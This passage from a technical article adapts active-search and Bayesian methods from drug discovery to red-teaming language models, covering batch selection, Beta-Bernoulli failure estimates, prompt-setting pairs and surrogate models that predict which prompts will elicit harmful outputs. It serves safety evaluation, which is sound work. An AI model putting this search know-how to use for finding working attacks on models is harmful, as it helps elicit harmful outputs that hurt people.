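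The gap also depends on how much one result reveals about other items. If all labels were independent, the best plan would be to query the T most likely items in any order, so neither batching nor adapting would make a difference. In some other search problems, the loss from batching is limited. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies a searcher who pays to open boxes of unknown value and can stop at any time. In that problem, using earlier results to choose later batches improves the outcome by at most a constant factor over fixing the batches beforehand. The improvement was 19% in an example tuned to show the difference.

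### Building a batch

Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible. A pool of 5,000 prompts contains about 10^120 different batches of 50, and each could produce 2^50 (about 10^15) different sets of results.

The simplest shortcut is the greedy batch, the b items with the highest current probabilities. It is the best choice for the last round, when there are no later queries to inform. In earlier rounds it can fill up with near-copies, whose results mostly repeat the same information.

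Sequential simulation instead builds the batch one item at a time:

1. The tester uses a one-at-a-time policy, such as greedy or ENS, to choose an item.
2. The tester invents a label for that item and updates the surrogate as if the label were real.
3. The tester repeats these two steps until the batch has b items.
4. The tester discards the invented labels, runs the whole batch and updates the surrogate with the real results.

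Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of inventing the label: drawing it at random according to the item's probability, taking the more likely label, always assuming a miss, and always assuming a hit.

The choice matters because an invented label changes the probabilities of similar items. In its simplest form, the nearest-neighbour surrogate in these experiments estimates an item's probability as

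p = (α + number of hits among tested neighbours) / (1 + number of tested neighbours)

where α is the assumed prevalence. Take α = 0.01 and an item with two tested neighbours, both hits. Its probability is 2.01/3, or 0.67. If the tester puts another of its neighbours in the batch and pretends that it missed, the probability falls to 2.01/4, or 0.50. Pretending that it hit would raise the probability to 3.01/4, or 0.75. Invented misses therefore push the next choice away from items already in the batch, while invented hits pull it closer.

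For the greedy policy, inventing misses also has a mathematical justification. Adding item x to a batch raises the chance of at least one hit by

P(all earlier picks miss) × P(x is a target, given that they all miss)

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so the best item to add is the one most likely to be a hit if every earlier pick missed. As long as a miss never raises another item's probability of being a hit, choosing items this way achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible chance of one or more hits. This guarantee does not apply when the goal is to find many hits.

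Random choice can also spread out a batch. To fill each place, Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of the unknown values from the surrogate and picks the item with the best value in that set. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) explains that independent draws naturally give varied picks, whereas a deterministic rule needs an extra mechanism to avoid redundant ones.

Batch-ENS scores the batch as a whole. With k queries left, a batch B has the score

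score(B) = sum of p(x | D) over B + E[ sum of the k − b largest p(x′ | D′) ]

Batch-ENS extends the ENS score from one item to b items, and D′ includes the labels of the whole batch. To keep the calculation manageable, Jiang and colleagues add items one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. They also use Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the average over all 2^b sets of labels with an average over 16 or 32 sets drawn at random from the surrogate. Batch-ENS therefore takes many possible outcomes into account, whereas sequential simulation uses a single invented one. They conjecture, but have not proved, that building the batch item by item gives a nearly optimal score.

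Using more label sets increases the number of hits, up to a point. In Jiang's thesis, for batches of 50, going from two sets to four raised the number of hits by 5.3%, and going from 16 to 32 raised it by 2.0%. Going from 32 to 64 added only 0.4%, which could easily be chance.

### What batches cost in practice

Jiang and colleagues repeated the earlier drug searches with different batch sizes, using ten of the 120 activity classes and again allowing 500 queries. The table shows the average number of actives found. The ENS columns with invented labels use sequential simulation, and batch-ENS uses 32 label sets.

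| Batch size | Rounds | Greedy | ENS, invented hits | ENS, invented misses | Batch-ENS | Batch-ENS over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 | 295.1 | 295.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 269.4 | 293.6 | 300.8 | 12% |
| 10 | 50 | 264.1 | 247.9 | 289.1 | 295.5 | 12% |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 210.3 | 280.7 | 288.8 | 12% |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 185.3 | 269.2 | 281.4 | 17% |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 148.7 | 241.0 | 263.5 | 27% |

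Greedy found 23% fewer actives when it chose queries in batches of 100 instead of one at a time, and batch-ENS found 11% fewer. Batch-ENS's planning made up for most of the lost feedback, since it found almost as many actives in five rounds as greedy found in 500. Even in batches of 100, greedy found about 75 times as many actives as random choice, which would find about three on average. Five rounds were therefore enough to keep most of the benefit of adapting.

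A badly built batch can lose much of that benefit. With batches of 100, ENS with invented hits found 29% fewer actives than the plain greedy batch. Jiang and colleagues also tried filling part of each batch with the most uncertain items and the rest with the most probable ones. Even with the best of nine proportions, this mixture found only 172 actives at batch size 100.

Batch-ENS did slightly better in batches of five than one at a time (300.8 against 295.1, p = 0.02). The best sequential policy can never do worse than the best batch policy, because a tester who sees each result as it arrives can ignore it. The exception must therefore come from chance or from ENS being an approximation. Jiang and colleagues suspect that small batches help by forcing ENS to explore a little more. Moderate batching also helped an adaptive method in *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026), a study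 of automatic prompt improvement, where parallel proposals beat one-at-a-time proposals by 3 and 6 percentage points on two held-out tests. The suggested reason there is that the one-at-a-time method adapted too closely to the examples that guided it.

The exception did not recur in the citation search, where batches of five reduced the number of papers ENS found from 187 to 170. In that search, the advantage of batch-ENS over greedy shrank from 21% for single queries to 2% for batches of 25, whereas on the metallic glasses it grew from 7% to 12%, so planning is not always worth more in large batches. The advantage may have shrunk in the citation search because it depended on following up individual results quickly.

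The citation data also show how closely spread and success went together. Jiang measured the spread of a batch by ranking the pool by distance from each item in it and averaging the ranks of the other items, so a higher number means a more varied batch. These are the results for batches of 20:

| Method | Spread | Papers found |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, invented hits | 1,299 | 131.9 |
| ENS, most likely labels | 1,683 | 135.7 |
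| ENS, randomly drawn labels | 2,402 | 142.8 |
| Greedy | 2,443 | 148.4 |
| ENS, invented misses | 2,587 | 152.9 |
| Batch-ENS | 3,126 | 154.2 |

The two columns rise together, but that alone does not prove that spread caused the extra hits. Inventing misses also did not improve the greedy policy on the drug data, where the averages matched those of the plain greedy batch at every batch size. On the metallic glasses, inventing misses was usually not the best rule for ENS. That experiment had only 30 runs per method, so the ranking could be partly due to chance, but batch-ENS looks like the safer choice for large batches.

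### Batches of model queries

QuickScope applies a version of sequential simulation to language models. It searches for benchmark question templates that a model reliably gets wrong, and can run the same template many times with different names and numbers. Half of each batch of 20 queries goes to the template with the highest observed error rate. QuickScope chooses the other half by simulation, treating each query as if it had returned the lowest error rate still plausible for its template. This assumption is milder than counting each query as a miss, and suits templates that the model gets wrong only some of the time.

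Lundy and colleagues gave each search 20,000 model calls, split into 1,000 batches. On two of three benchmarks, the ten hardest templates that QuickScope found had error rates above 99% when retested, while the top templates from uniform sampling averaged below 98%. The comparison shows that adapting in batches can work on language models, although the failures were not harmful outputs. It did not include a one-at-a-time version, so it does not measure how much batching reduced the search's effectiveness.

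For red teaming, the drug results suggest using smaller rounds than the computing system allows. A system that runs thousands of queries in parallel could finish a budget of 2,000 in one round, but that would leave no chance to adapt. If a query and its automated judgement take 30 seconds, sending all 2,000 one at a time would take almost 17 hours, while 20 rounds of 100 would take ten minutes and 100 rounds of 20 would take 50 minutes. Waiting another 40 minutes for 80 more chances to learn is probably worthwhile if prompts resemble compounds in the relevant ways. Starting with small rounds and enlarging them later, as in the invented pool, also makes sense, although Jiang and colleagues tested only fixed sizes.

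If people judge the outputs at five minutes each, 2,000 outputs take one person about 167 hours, however quickly the model produces them. Results from a plate of compounds arrive together, but a reviewer labels outputs one by one, so the tester could update the surrogate after every label with almost no delay. If four reviewers work in parallel, the tester could choose a new output whenever one of them finishes, provisionally treating the three still under review as harmless. The tester could also have the model generate thousands of outputs in advance and use the policy to select which ones people read. These are inferences from the chemistry experiments, and they depend on the verdict on one output helping to predict the verdicts on others.

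## How a prompt differs from a compound

Active search assumes that an item keeps its label once a test has revealed it, that the pool is finite, that the labels are correct, that similar items tend to share a label, and that a test takes far more resources than the computation that selects it. All five assumptions come close to holding in chemistry. For prompts, the first is false, and the other four hold only in part or only for some kinds of testing.

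### One output does not settle a prompt

In active search, an item leaves the pool after one test. We learn much less from one test of a prompt, because a refusal shows only that the output was safe that time (*Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026).

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the same request receives different labels. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and a judge labelled each output a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Some of these requests only varied between a refusal and a partial answer. With two labels instead of three, the average across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as harmful, and to 11.4% if they counted as safe.

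Even with the temperature set to zero, a request does not always get the same label. The model then always picks the most likely next word, so the seed should make no difference, but 5% to 12% of requests still changed label between seeds. Small rounding differences in the hardware probably explain why Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text on all five runs for only 154 requests. For nine of those 154, the judge gave different labels to the identical texts.

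A hit may also not recur. Broadwater and Broadwater found seven Qwen prompts that failed at least once in five draws and then never failed in 150 separate draws. Judge errors could explain this, but so could chance, since a prompt that fails one time in 200 has a 47% chance of producing 150 harmless outputs in a row. A tester therefore has to keep tested prompts in the pool and replace each prompt's label with an estimate of its failure probability.

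### Updating a failure probability

A common way to make this estimate starts with a Beta distribution, which describes how failure probabilities vary across prompts before any testing. Its two parameters, a and b, act like imaginary hits and misses. The chance that a new prompt fails on its first draw is a/(a + b). After h hits and m misses, the distribution for that prompt becomes Beta(a + h, b + m), and the chance that the next draw fails is

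(a + h) / (a + b + h + m)

After k misses and no hits, the Beta-Bernoulli update puts a prompt's chance of a hit on the next draw at a/(a + b + k). With a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, an untested prompt has a 5% chance of a hit. One miss lowers this to 3.3%, and five misses lower it to 1.4%. A hit on the first draw raises it to 1.1/3, or about 37%.

The estimate moves so quickly because Beta(0.1, 1.9) describes a very uneven pool. About 69% of prompts have a failure probability below 1%, and about 2% have one above 50%. A single hit is therefore strong evidence that the prompt belongs to the small group that fails often. Under Beta(5, 95), the average is also 5%, but most prompts are close to it, so five misses lower the estimate only to 4.8%. If a and b shrink towards zero in the same proportion, each prompt either always fails or never does, so one draw is enough to tell which, as it is for a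 compound.

Real pools often look uneven in this way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Beta distributions to results from repeated trials of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the fitted a was below 1, which means failure probabilities clustered near zero. The fitted b ranged from 0.44 to 16.16, so no single prior suits every test.

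The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that almost never or almost always failed. If many prompts never fail, a long run of misses should lower the estimate faster than the formula does. A tester could model these prompts as a separate group with a failure probability of zero.

Choosing a and b takes data. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that ten draws per request gave a much better fit than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000. But ten draws on each of 159 prompts would use 1,590 of the 2,000 queries in the running example. It may be more sensible to start with values from an earlier test of a similar model and revise them as results arrive, although Feng and colleagues warn that fitted values may not carry over to a different set of requests.

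### Searching over pairs of prompts and settings

A prompt's failure probability depends on the settings, and the system prompt can change it a great deal. Broadwater and Broadwater ran each of 313 harmful requests 25 times on Qwen 2.5 7B. The number of requests that failed at least once fell from 57 without a safety system prompt to six with a short one.

It is therefore natural to search over pairs of one prompt and one setting. The running example has 20,000 such pairs. This pool is finite only because the tester chose a few values from a continuous range of temperatures and stopped at 5,000 prompts, although a model could generate more. The random seed is best left out of the pair because there is no reason to expect seed 43 to be riskier than seed 42. Varying the seed gives repeated draws from the same pair.

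With 2,000 queries, at least 18,000 of the 20,000 pairs will remain untested. A surrogate can still estimate their failure probabilities from results on similar prompts and similar settings. The nearest-neighbour surrogate in the drug searches already has the right form, because its formula is a Beta-Bernoulli update that uses the labels of neighbouring compounds in place of repeated draws.

To extend it to pairs, the tester can give every past draw a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the similarity of the prompts times the similarity of the settings. The estimate for a pair is then

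p = (a + total weight of hits) / (a + b + total weight of all draws)

Suppose the prior is Beta(0.1, 1.9) and the only result so far is one hit. For the prompt and setting that produced it, the hit has weight 1 and the estimate is 1.1/3, or about 37%. For the same prompt under a setting with similarity 0.5, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6/2.5, or 24%. For a different prompt with similarity 0.5 under that second setting, the weight is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.35/2.25, or about 16%.

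A weakness of this method is that many loosely related results can outweigh a pair's own record. For example, 100 draws with weight 0.25 count as much as 25 draws on the pair itself. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how often models answer reasoning questions correctly, limits this problem with a different approach. A fitted model predicts the chance of success for each question under each configuration, and this prediction becomes the mean of a Beta distribution for repeated samples. The researchers fitted the Beta part on 1,400 questions, with ten samples for each question and configuration.

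For harmful outputs, the tester would set a = cm and b = c(1 − m), where m is the predicted failure probability and c is the number of draws the prediction counts for. With c = 2 and m = 5%, the prior is again Beta(0.1, 1.9). If hits on related pairs raise m to 15%, the prior becomes Beta(0.3, 1.7), and five misses on the pair itself then lower the estimate to 4.3%. The prediction never counts for more than two draws, however many related results there are.

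The prediction also has to allow for the same setting affecting prompts differently. In the Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, a higher temperature made harm less likely for many requests and more likely for others. The simplest model, which adds one effect for the prompt and another for the setting, cannot capture this because it assumes that raising the temperature pushes every prompt in the same direction. The surrogate therefore needs to learn which kinds of prompt respond to which settings.

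### Similar wording, different risk

Sharing information between prompts only helps if similar prompts tend to fail together. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the failure probability of each version. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the most harmful of the 25 versions, though a change that large may not be typical.

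A surrogate can tolerate such jumps if similar prompts still fail together more often than unrelated ones. They did in Broadwater and Broadwater's test, where choosing the prompts most similar to known failures uncovered hidden failures at 1.7 to 2.4 times the rate of random selection, depending on the model. This gain is useful but much smaller than the thirtyfold improvements in the drug searches, which also benefited from updating after every result. A tester should probably treat a paraphrase as a related item with its own failure probability, and give it a similarity well below 1.

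### Wrong labels and cheap queries

Active search also assumes every label is correct. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 outputs, so the Beta-Bernoulli update estimates how often the judge labels outputs harmful, which may differ from how often they are harmful. False hits mislead the search more than false misses. With a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, a false hit raises an untested prompt's estimated hit rate from 5% to 37%, so the search sends it more queries, while a false miss lowers the estimate only to 3.3%. It is therefore worth rechecking hits before following them up, which adds little work when hits are rare.

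A more systematic approach is to plan for two kinds of test. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) runs a faster, less reliable test alongside the usual slow one. In its illustration, the fast test takes half as long, so there is time for 18 fast queries alongside ten slow ones. A tester of language models could use an automated judge as the fast test and a human reviewer as the slow one.

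The chemists' assumption that a test takes far more time or money than choosing what to test holds only for some projects. In the drug searches, ENS took roughly seven seconds per choice, which is trivial next to a laboratory test, but a language model can write a short reply in that time. When a query costs a fraction of a cent and thousands can run in parallel, a tester may do better to spend the planning money on extra random queries. Preparing the prompt can take even more computation than choosing it. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that in one common method of optimising a test prompt, drawing the final output takes less than 0.01% of the computation. The assumption does hold for agent runs at $1.84 each and for outputs that an expert has to read.

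### When planning ahead gains nothing

Repeated draws also change which policy is best. The greedy policy is optimal if prompts are independent, so that a result on one gives no information about another, and if each failing prompt counts only once. Every miss on a prompt then lowers the chance that another query on it will add a new failing prompt, and a hit reduces that chance to zero because the prompt has already been counted.

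An interchange argument shows why. Suppose each prompt has a stack of cards, and each card shows the chance that the next draw adds a new failing prompt. Each query takes the top card of one stack, and the expected number of failing prompts is the average total of the numbers taken. The greedy policy always takes the highest card showing. Because the numbers never rise from one card to the next within a stack, 2,000 greedy queries collect the 2,000 highest cards in all the stacks. Any other policy takes at least one card that the tester could exchange for an equal or higher one.

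The same principle appears in research on bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and collects a reward each time. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) restates a 2016 result that greedy choice is optimal when the expected rewards are known and each option's reward only falls with use.

A similar rule solves an older problem about finding an object hidden in one of several boxes, where a search of the right box may miss it. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the solution, which David Blackwell and William Black found independently in the 1960s. The searcher should search the box with the highest current chance of success per unit of time. Suppose two boxes are equally likely to hold the object, and a search of the right box has a 50% chance of finding it. A miss in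 one box lowers its probability to 1/3 and raises the other's to 2/3. The searcher therefore switches to the other box, and after another miss the two are equal again.

If every prompt in the running example starts with Beta(0.1, 1.9), the greedy policy queries 2,000 different prompts once each, because an untested prompt has a 5% chance of failing and a prompt that has already been queried without failing always has a lower one. This policy finds 100 failing prompts on average. Querying 400 prompts five times each would find about 55.

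Planning ahead, as ENS does, cannot improve on this. When each failing prompt counts once, planning can help only if testing one prompt provides information about others, including information about the pool as a whole. For instance, if the tester is unsure of a and b, every result is also evidence about the untested prompts.

### When every harmful output counts

If every harmful output counts, a hit makes a prompt a better choice for the next query instead of ruling it out. With a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, the first hit raises the estimated chance of another to about 37%, so the greedy policy stays on that prompt. The estimate would fall back to 5%, the value for an untested prompt, only after 19 misses in a row. The tester may end up with hundreds of harmful outputs from a handful of prompts.

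Looking ahead can now pay even when prompts are independent. Suppose that one prompt is known to fail 6% of the time, that another is untested with Beta(0.1, 1.9), and that two queries remain. Two draws on the known prompt yield 0.120 harmful outputs on average. Starting with the untested prompt, staying on it after a hit and switching after a miss yields

0.05 × (1 + 0.367) + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.125

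The untested prompt is the better first choice despite its lower chance of failing, because its result helps decide where to send the second query.

This planning can remain simple. Garnett and colleagues note that when outcomes are independent, a version of active search becomes a bandit problem that a Gittins index can solve. The index rates each option separately and includes the value of learning more about it. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes choosing the highest-rated option as nearly as simple as looking one step ahead. The index does not exactly solve every problem with a fixed number of queries, but it at least lets the tester rate each independent prompt without planning over every combination.

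### The cluster example with noise

When prompts share information, random outputs make it less valuable. In the earlier example of isolated items and a cluster, suppose instead that the cluster is vulnerable with probability 0.4 and that, if it is, each draw on it fails half the time. The first draw on the cluster still fails with probability 0.2, and a fresh isolated prompt still fails with probability 0.3. Each failing prompt counts once, and the cluster has plenty of prompts.

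| Queries left | Start with the cluster | Isolated prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

With four queries left, the first draw on the cluster has a 0.2 chance of producing a hit. If it does, the tester knows that the cluster is vulnerable and expects 0.5 hits from each of the other three queries, for a total of 2.5 including the first. If the first draw is harmless, the tester does best to use the other three queries on isolated prompts, with 0.9 expected hits. The expected total is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.22.

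With noise, exploring the cluster is worthwhile only when at least four queries remain, compared with two without noise. In both versions, the first query to the cluster has a 0.2 chance of a hit instead of 0.3, so it loses 0.1 expected hits. Without noise, a hit raises the chance on each later query from 0.3 to 1. Since a hit comes 20% of the time, each later query adds 0.14 expected hits on average, and one is enough to make up the loss. With noise, a hit raises the chance only from 0.3 to 0.5, so each later query adds 0.04 on average and it takes three to make up the loss.

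Noise also makes a miss less conclusive. Without noise, one harmless result ruled out the whole cluster, but now it lowers the chance that the cluster is vulnerable from 0.4 to 0.25. If nine queries remain after that miss, the cluster is worth trying once more. A policy for language models should therefore be more reluctant to explore when the budget is short, and should try a cluster more times before giving up when the budget is long.

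### Results that go out of date

A compound's activity does not change between tests, but a developer may update a model halfway through a search, and the tester may not know. Broadwater and Broadwater ran their models through a commercial service and did not record exactly which revisions produced their results. Their method assumes that conditions stay the same, and they call for evaluating the system again when its configuration changes.

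Updates can also remove the justification for greedy choice. Bandit researchers call options "rested" if they change only with use and "restless" if they change on their own. According to *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026), greedy choice is optimal when the declining options are all rested or all restless, but it can be suboptimal when a problem contains both kinds.

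Suppose a tester has two prompts and can make one query before an update and one after. Prompt A is untested and has a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, which gives it a 5% chance of failing, and the update will not affect it. Prompt B has a 4% chance of failing now, but the update will fix it. The greedy policy queries A first and, if A does not fail, queries it again, for an expected 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.033 = 0.082 failing prompts. Querying B before the update and A afterwards yields 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.090. A tester who knows that an update is coming should therefore give some priority to prompts that it may fix.

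After an update, the old results still carry some information, so the tester can count each old draw as a fraction of a new one. For a prompt with a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior and five old misses, the estimated hit rate is 3.3% if the five misses count as one, and 1.4% if they count in full. Hits may need a larger discount than misses if the developer used the reported failures to retrain the model, because its behaviour is most likely to have changed on those prompts. The tester can set the discounts by rerunning a sample of old hits and misses on the new version and measuring how well the old results predict the new ones.

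## Models that predict which prompts will fail

A surrogate produces the probabilities that search policies rely on. It needs a measure of how similar two prompts are and a rule for estimating the probabilities for untested prompts from results on tested ones. Most of the chemistry experiments used a count of hits among an item's neighbours. Testers of language models have also used Gaussian processes, logistic regression and boosted trees. Some of these methods also show how uncertain an estimate is, which matters when a policy plans ahead.

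### Counting hits among similar items

The nearest-neighbour surrogate needs no training. For the drug searches, Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two compounds as the number of fingerprint features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Each compound's neighbours were the 100 compounds most similar to it. After every test, the surrogate updates each compound's probability with the formula given earlier, (α + hits) / (1 + tested neighbours).

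For prompts, a text embedding can replace the fingerprint. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

Garnett and colleagues used 50 neighbours and set α to 0.1 in their citation search. A paper with no tested neighbours therefore had a 10% probability of being a target. A single tested neighbour raised this to 1.1/2, or 55%, if it was a target, and lowered it to 0.1/2, or 5%, if it was not.

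The number of tested neighbours also gives a simple measure of uncertainty. With α = 0.1, an item with one hit among ten tested neighbours has a probability of 1.1/11, or 10%, the same as an item with no tested neighbours. One more hit nearby would raise the first item's probability to only 17.5%, but the second's to 55%. The greedy policy treats the two items alike, while ENS takes the difference into account.

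The surrogate's main weakness is that it can't learn which kinds of similarity matter. Two prompts may count as similar because they share a topic, even if the target model's refusals depend mostly on phrasing.

### What a Gaussian process adds

A Gaussian process starts with an estimate m(x) for every prompt x and a covariance k(x, x′) for every pair, which states how strongly failure on one goes with failure on the other. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project, use one as the surrogate for testing AI models. Suppose the tester runs prompt x₁ and records y = 1 for a harmful output or y = 0 for a harmless one. The estimate for another prompt x then becomes

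new mean = m(x) + w × (y − m(x₁))

new variance = k(x, x) − w × k(x, x₁)

where w = k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²), and σ² is the variance of the random noise in a single result. The estimate for x moves in proportion to how surprising the result was and how closely the two prompts are related.

With many results, the same calculation uses matrices:

mean(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

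Here X is the list of tested prompts, y is the list of their results, and K is the matrix of covariances among the tested prompts, with σ² added along the diagonal. Multiplying by K⁻¹ stops ten near-identical prompts from counting as ten independent pieces of evidence, as they would in a simple count of neighbours.

For example, suppose two similar prompts each have a starting estimate of 5% and a variance of 0.03, with noise of 0.02 and a covariance of 0.024 between them. Then w = 0.024/(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.48. A harmful output on one prompt raises the other's estimate to 0.05 + 0.48 × 0.95, or about 51%, and a harmless one lowers it to 2.6%. In both cases the other prompt's variance falls from 0.03 to about 0.018.

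In a Gaussian model of yes/no labels, the variance depends on which prompts the tester has run but not on whether the outputs were harmful. With the Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior used earlier, a harmless output halves the variance of a prompt's failure probability, from 0.016 to 0.008, while a harmful one raises it to 0.058, because a prompt that has failed once could have almost any failure probability. The Gaussian model does not capture this difference, which is large when failures are rare. It also assumes the same noise for every prompt, although yes/no results vary most when the failure probability is near 50%. Its estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the covariance in the example were −0.024, a harmful output would put the other prompt's estimated failure probability at −41%.

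A Gaussian process classifier keeps its predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 by passing the Gaussian values through a curve, but it no longer has an exact formula for its predictions. Huang and colleagues chose the plain Gaussian version because it has one. When they also tried a classifier to estimate how often a model fails on two question sets, its error was 16.5 percentage points on one and 5.2 on the other, compared with 6.2 and 6.5 for random sampling. They say the classifier needs more work before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

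Despite these faults, a Gaussian process suits policies that plan ahead, because it provides uncertainty estimates and predicts how each result would change the other estimates. ENS would need more computation with a Gaussian process than with the nearest-neighbour model, since one result can change the estimate for every prompt in the pool. The computation is still manageable for 5,000 prompts.

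### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a prompt, such as each number in its embedding, by a weight. It adds these products to a constant to get a score s, then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training chooses the weights that best fit the past results, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Boosted trees instead calculate s by adding up small amounts from a series of decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes/no tests to the features, such as whether the prompt has more than 40 words, and the results determine the amount it adds. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Broadwater and Broadwater used 120 trees, each at most three tests deep. The features were 1,024 embedding numbers and 35 simple measures of the text, including length, punctuation and readability.

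In their usual form, both methods return a single number that doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 3% estimate may rest on hundreds of similar prompts or on none. A tester could train many copies of the model on random resamples of the results and measure how much their predictions differ, but this is only a rough guide to the uncertainty. ENS would also require estimating how each possible result would change the model's predictions. With 5,000 candidates and two possible labels, simply retraining the model for each result would mean fitting 10,000 models before every query. These methods are therefore better suited to a greedy policy that retrains between batches.

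### Finding failures that five draws missed

Broadwater and Broadwater tested how well such models can identify prompts that look safe but are not. In their AIR-Bench test, described earlier, they drew five outputs per prompt, and then 150 per prompt in a separate run. Qwen failed at least once on roughly twice as many prompts in the second run. For another model, Gemma 3n E4B, the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290, while the share of unsafe outputs stayed at 0.63%.

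The study concentrated on prompts with no failures in the first five draws. Of Qwen's 4,923 such prompts, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the 150-draw run, as did 214 of Gemma's 5,610 (3.8%). The surrogate had to predict which of these prompts would fail, using only the five-draw results.

The researchers divided the prompts into five parts, keeping prompts with the same intent together so that no prompt's score would depend on results for others with that intent. They trained the surrogate on four parts and used it to score the fifth, repeating this until every prompt had a score.

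Of the 493 Qwen prompts that the boosted trees ranked in the top tenth, 201 later failed. These made up 25.4% of all later Qwen failures, a lift of 2.54 (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the top tenth later failed. These made up 18.7% of all later Gemma failures, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36). The table compares this ranking with others.

| How the prompts were ranked | Lift, Qwen | Lift, Gemma |
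|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, embeddings and text measures | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Boosted trees, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Boosted trees, embeddings only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Boosted trees, text measures only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Average similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 nearest neighbours that failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, embeddings and text measures | 1.63 | 1.54 |
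| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The simple neighbour rules did almost as well as the boosted trees. On Gemma, the best tree model found 44 failing prompts and the 20-neighbour rule found 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not formally test such differences, and its confidence intervals leave out the variation from retraining the models. A tester could reasonably start with a neighbour rule, which is also easy to update after every result.

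Logistic regression did worse, perhaps because a single weighted sum can't easily describe several separate groups of risky prompts. The useful features can also vary a lot between models. For example, choosing the longest prompts worked fairly well for Gemma but was worse than random for Qwen.

A lift of 2.54 is useful but far from the maximum. A perfect ranking would have filled Qwen's top tenth entirely with failing prompts, for a lift of about 6.2. Gemma's maximum was 10, because all 214 of its failing prompts would fit in the top tenth. For Qwen, the ranking reduced the number of outputs needed to find each new failing prompt from about 935 to about 370, not counting the 28,470 outputs in the first run.

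The researchers ranked the prompts once and did not update the ranking as the 150-draw results came in, so their study measures how well a surrogate predicts failures but doesn't show what an adaptive search could find. Updating may help a lot, as it did in the drug searches, where greedy search clearly beat a one-shot ranking. An adaptive tester could also learn from failures on requests with the same intent, which the researchers deliberately withheld.

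A smaller test on 313 StrongREJECT prompts gave lifts between 1.25 and 4.98, but had too few failures to be convincing. The lift of 4.98 came from finding one of only two hidden failures.

### Learning from other models' failures

A tester may already have results for the same prompts on other models. Huang and colleagues use such results to set a Gaussian process's starting estimates and covariances. The starting estimate for a prompt is the share of the other models that failed on it. The covariance between two prompts is positive if the same models tended to fail on both, and negative if models that failed on one tended to pass the other.

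Suppose four earlier models have answered questions A, B and C. Models 1 and 2 failed on A and B, while models 3 and 4 failed only on C. A new model's estimated chance of failing starts at 50% on every question. If it fails on A, the estimate for B rises and the estimate for C falls, to 90% and 10% if the noise variance is 1/12. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the questions, so it can link questions that look nothing alike.

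The researchers tested this prior by estimating how often Gemini 2.5 Flash fails on nine datasets after checking 1% of the questions (7 to 20 per dataset). A failure was a wrong answer or, on the safety datasets, a judgement that disagreed with human ratings, so the experiment did not measure how often the model produced harmful outputs.

They averaged the Gaussian process's estimates over all the questions and chose each new question to reduce the variance of that average as much as possible. The table gives the errors in percentage points. The two embedding methods had no earlier results on the dataset being estimated. One used unmodified embeddings and a starting estimate of 50% for every question. The other adjusted its embeddings using results from other datasets.

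| Dataset | Random sampling | Other models' scores | Plain embeddings | Adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety ratings) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| DIVE (image safety ratings) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
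| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
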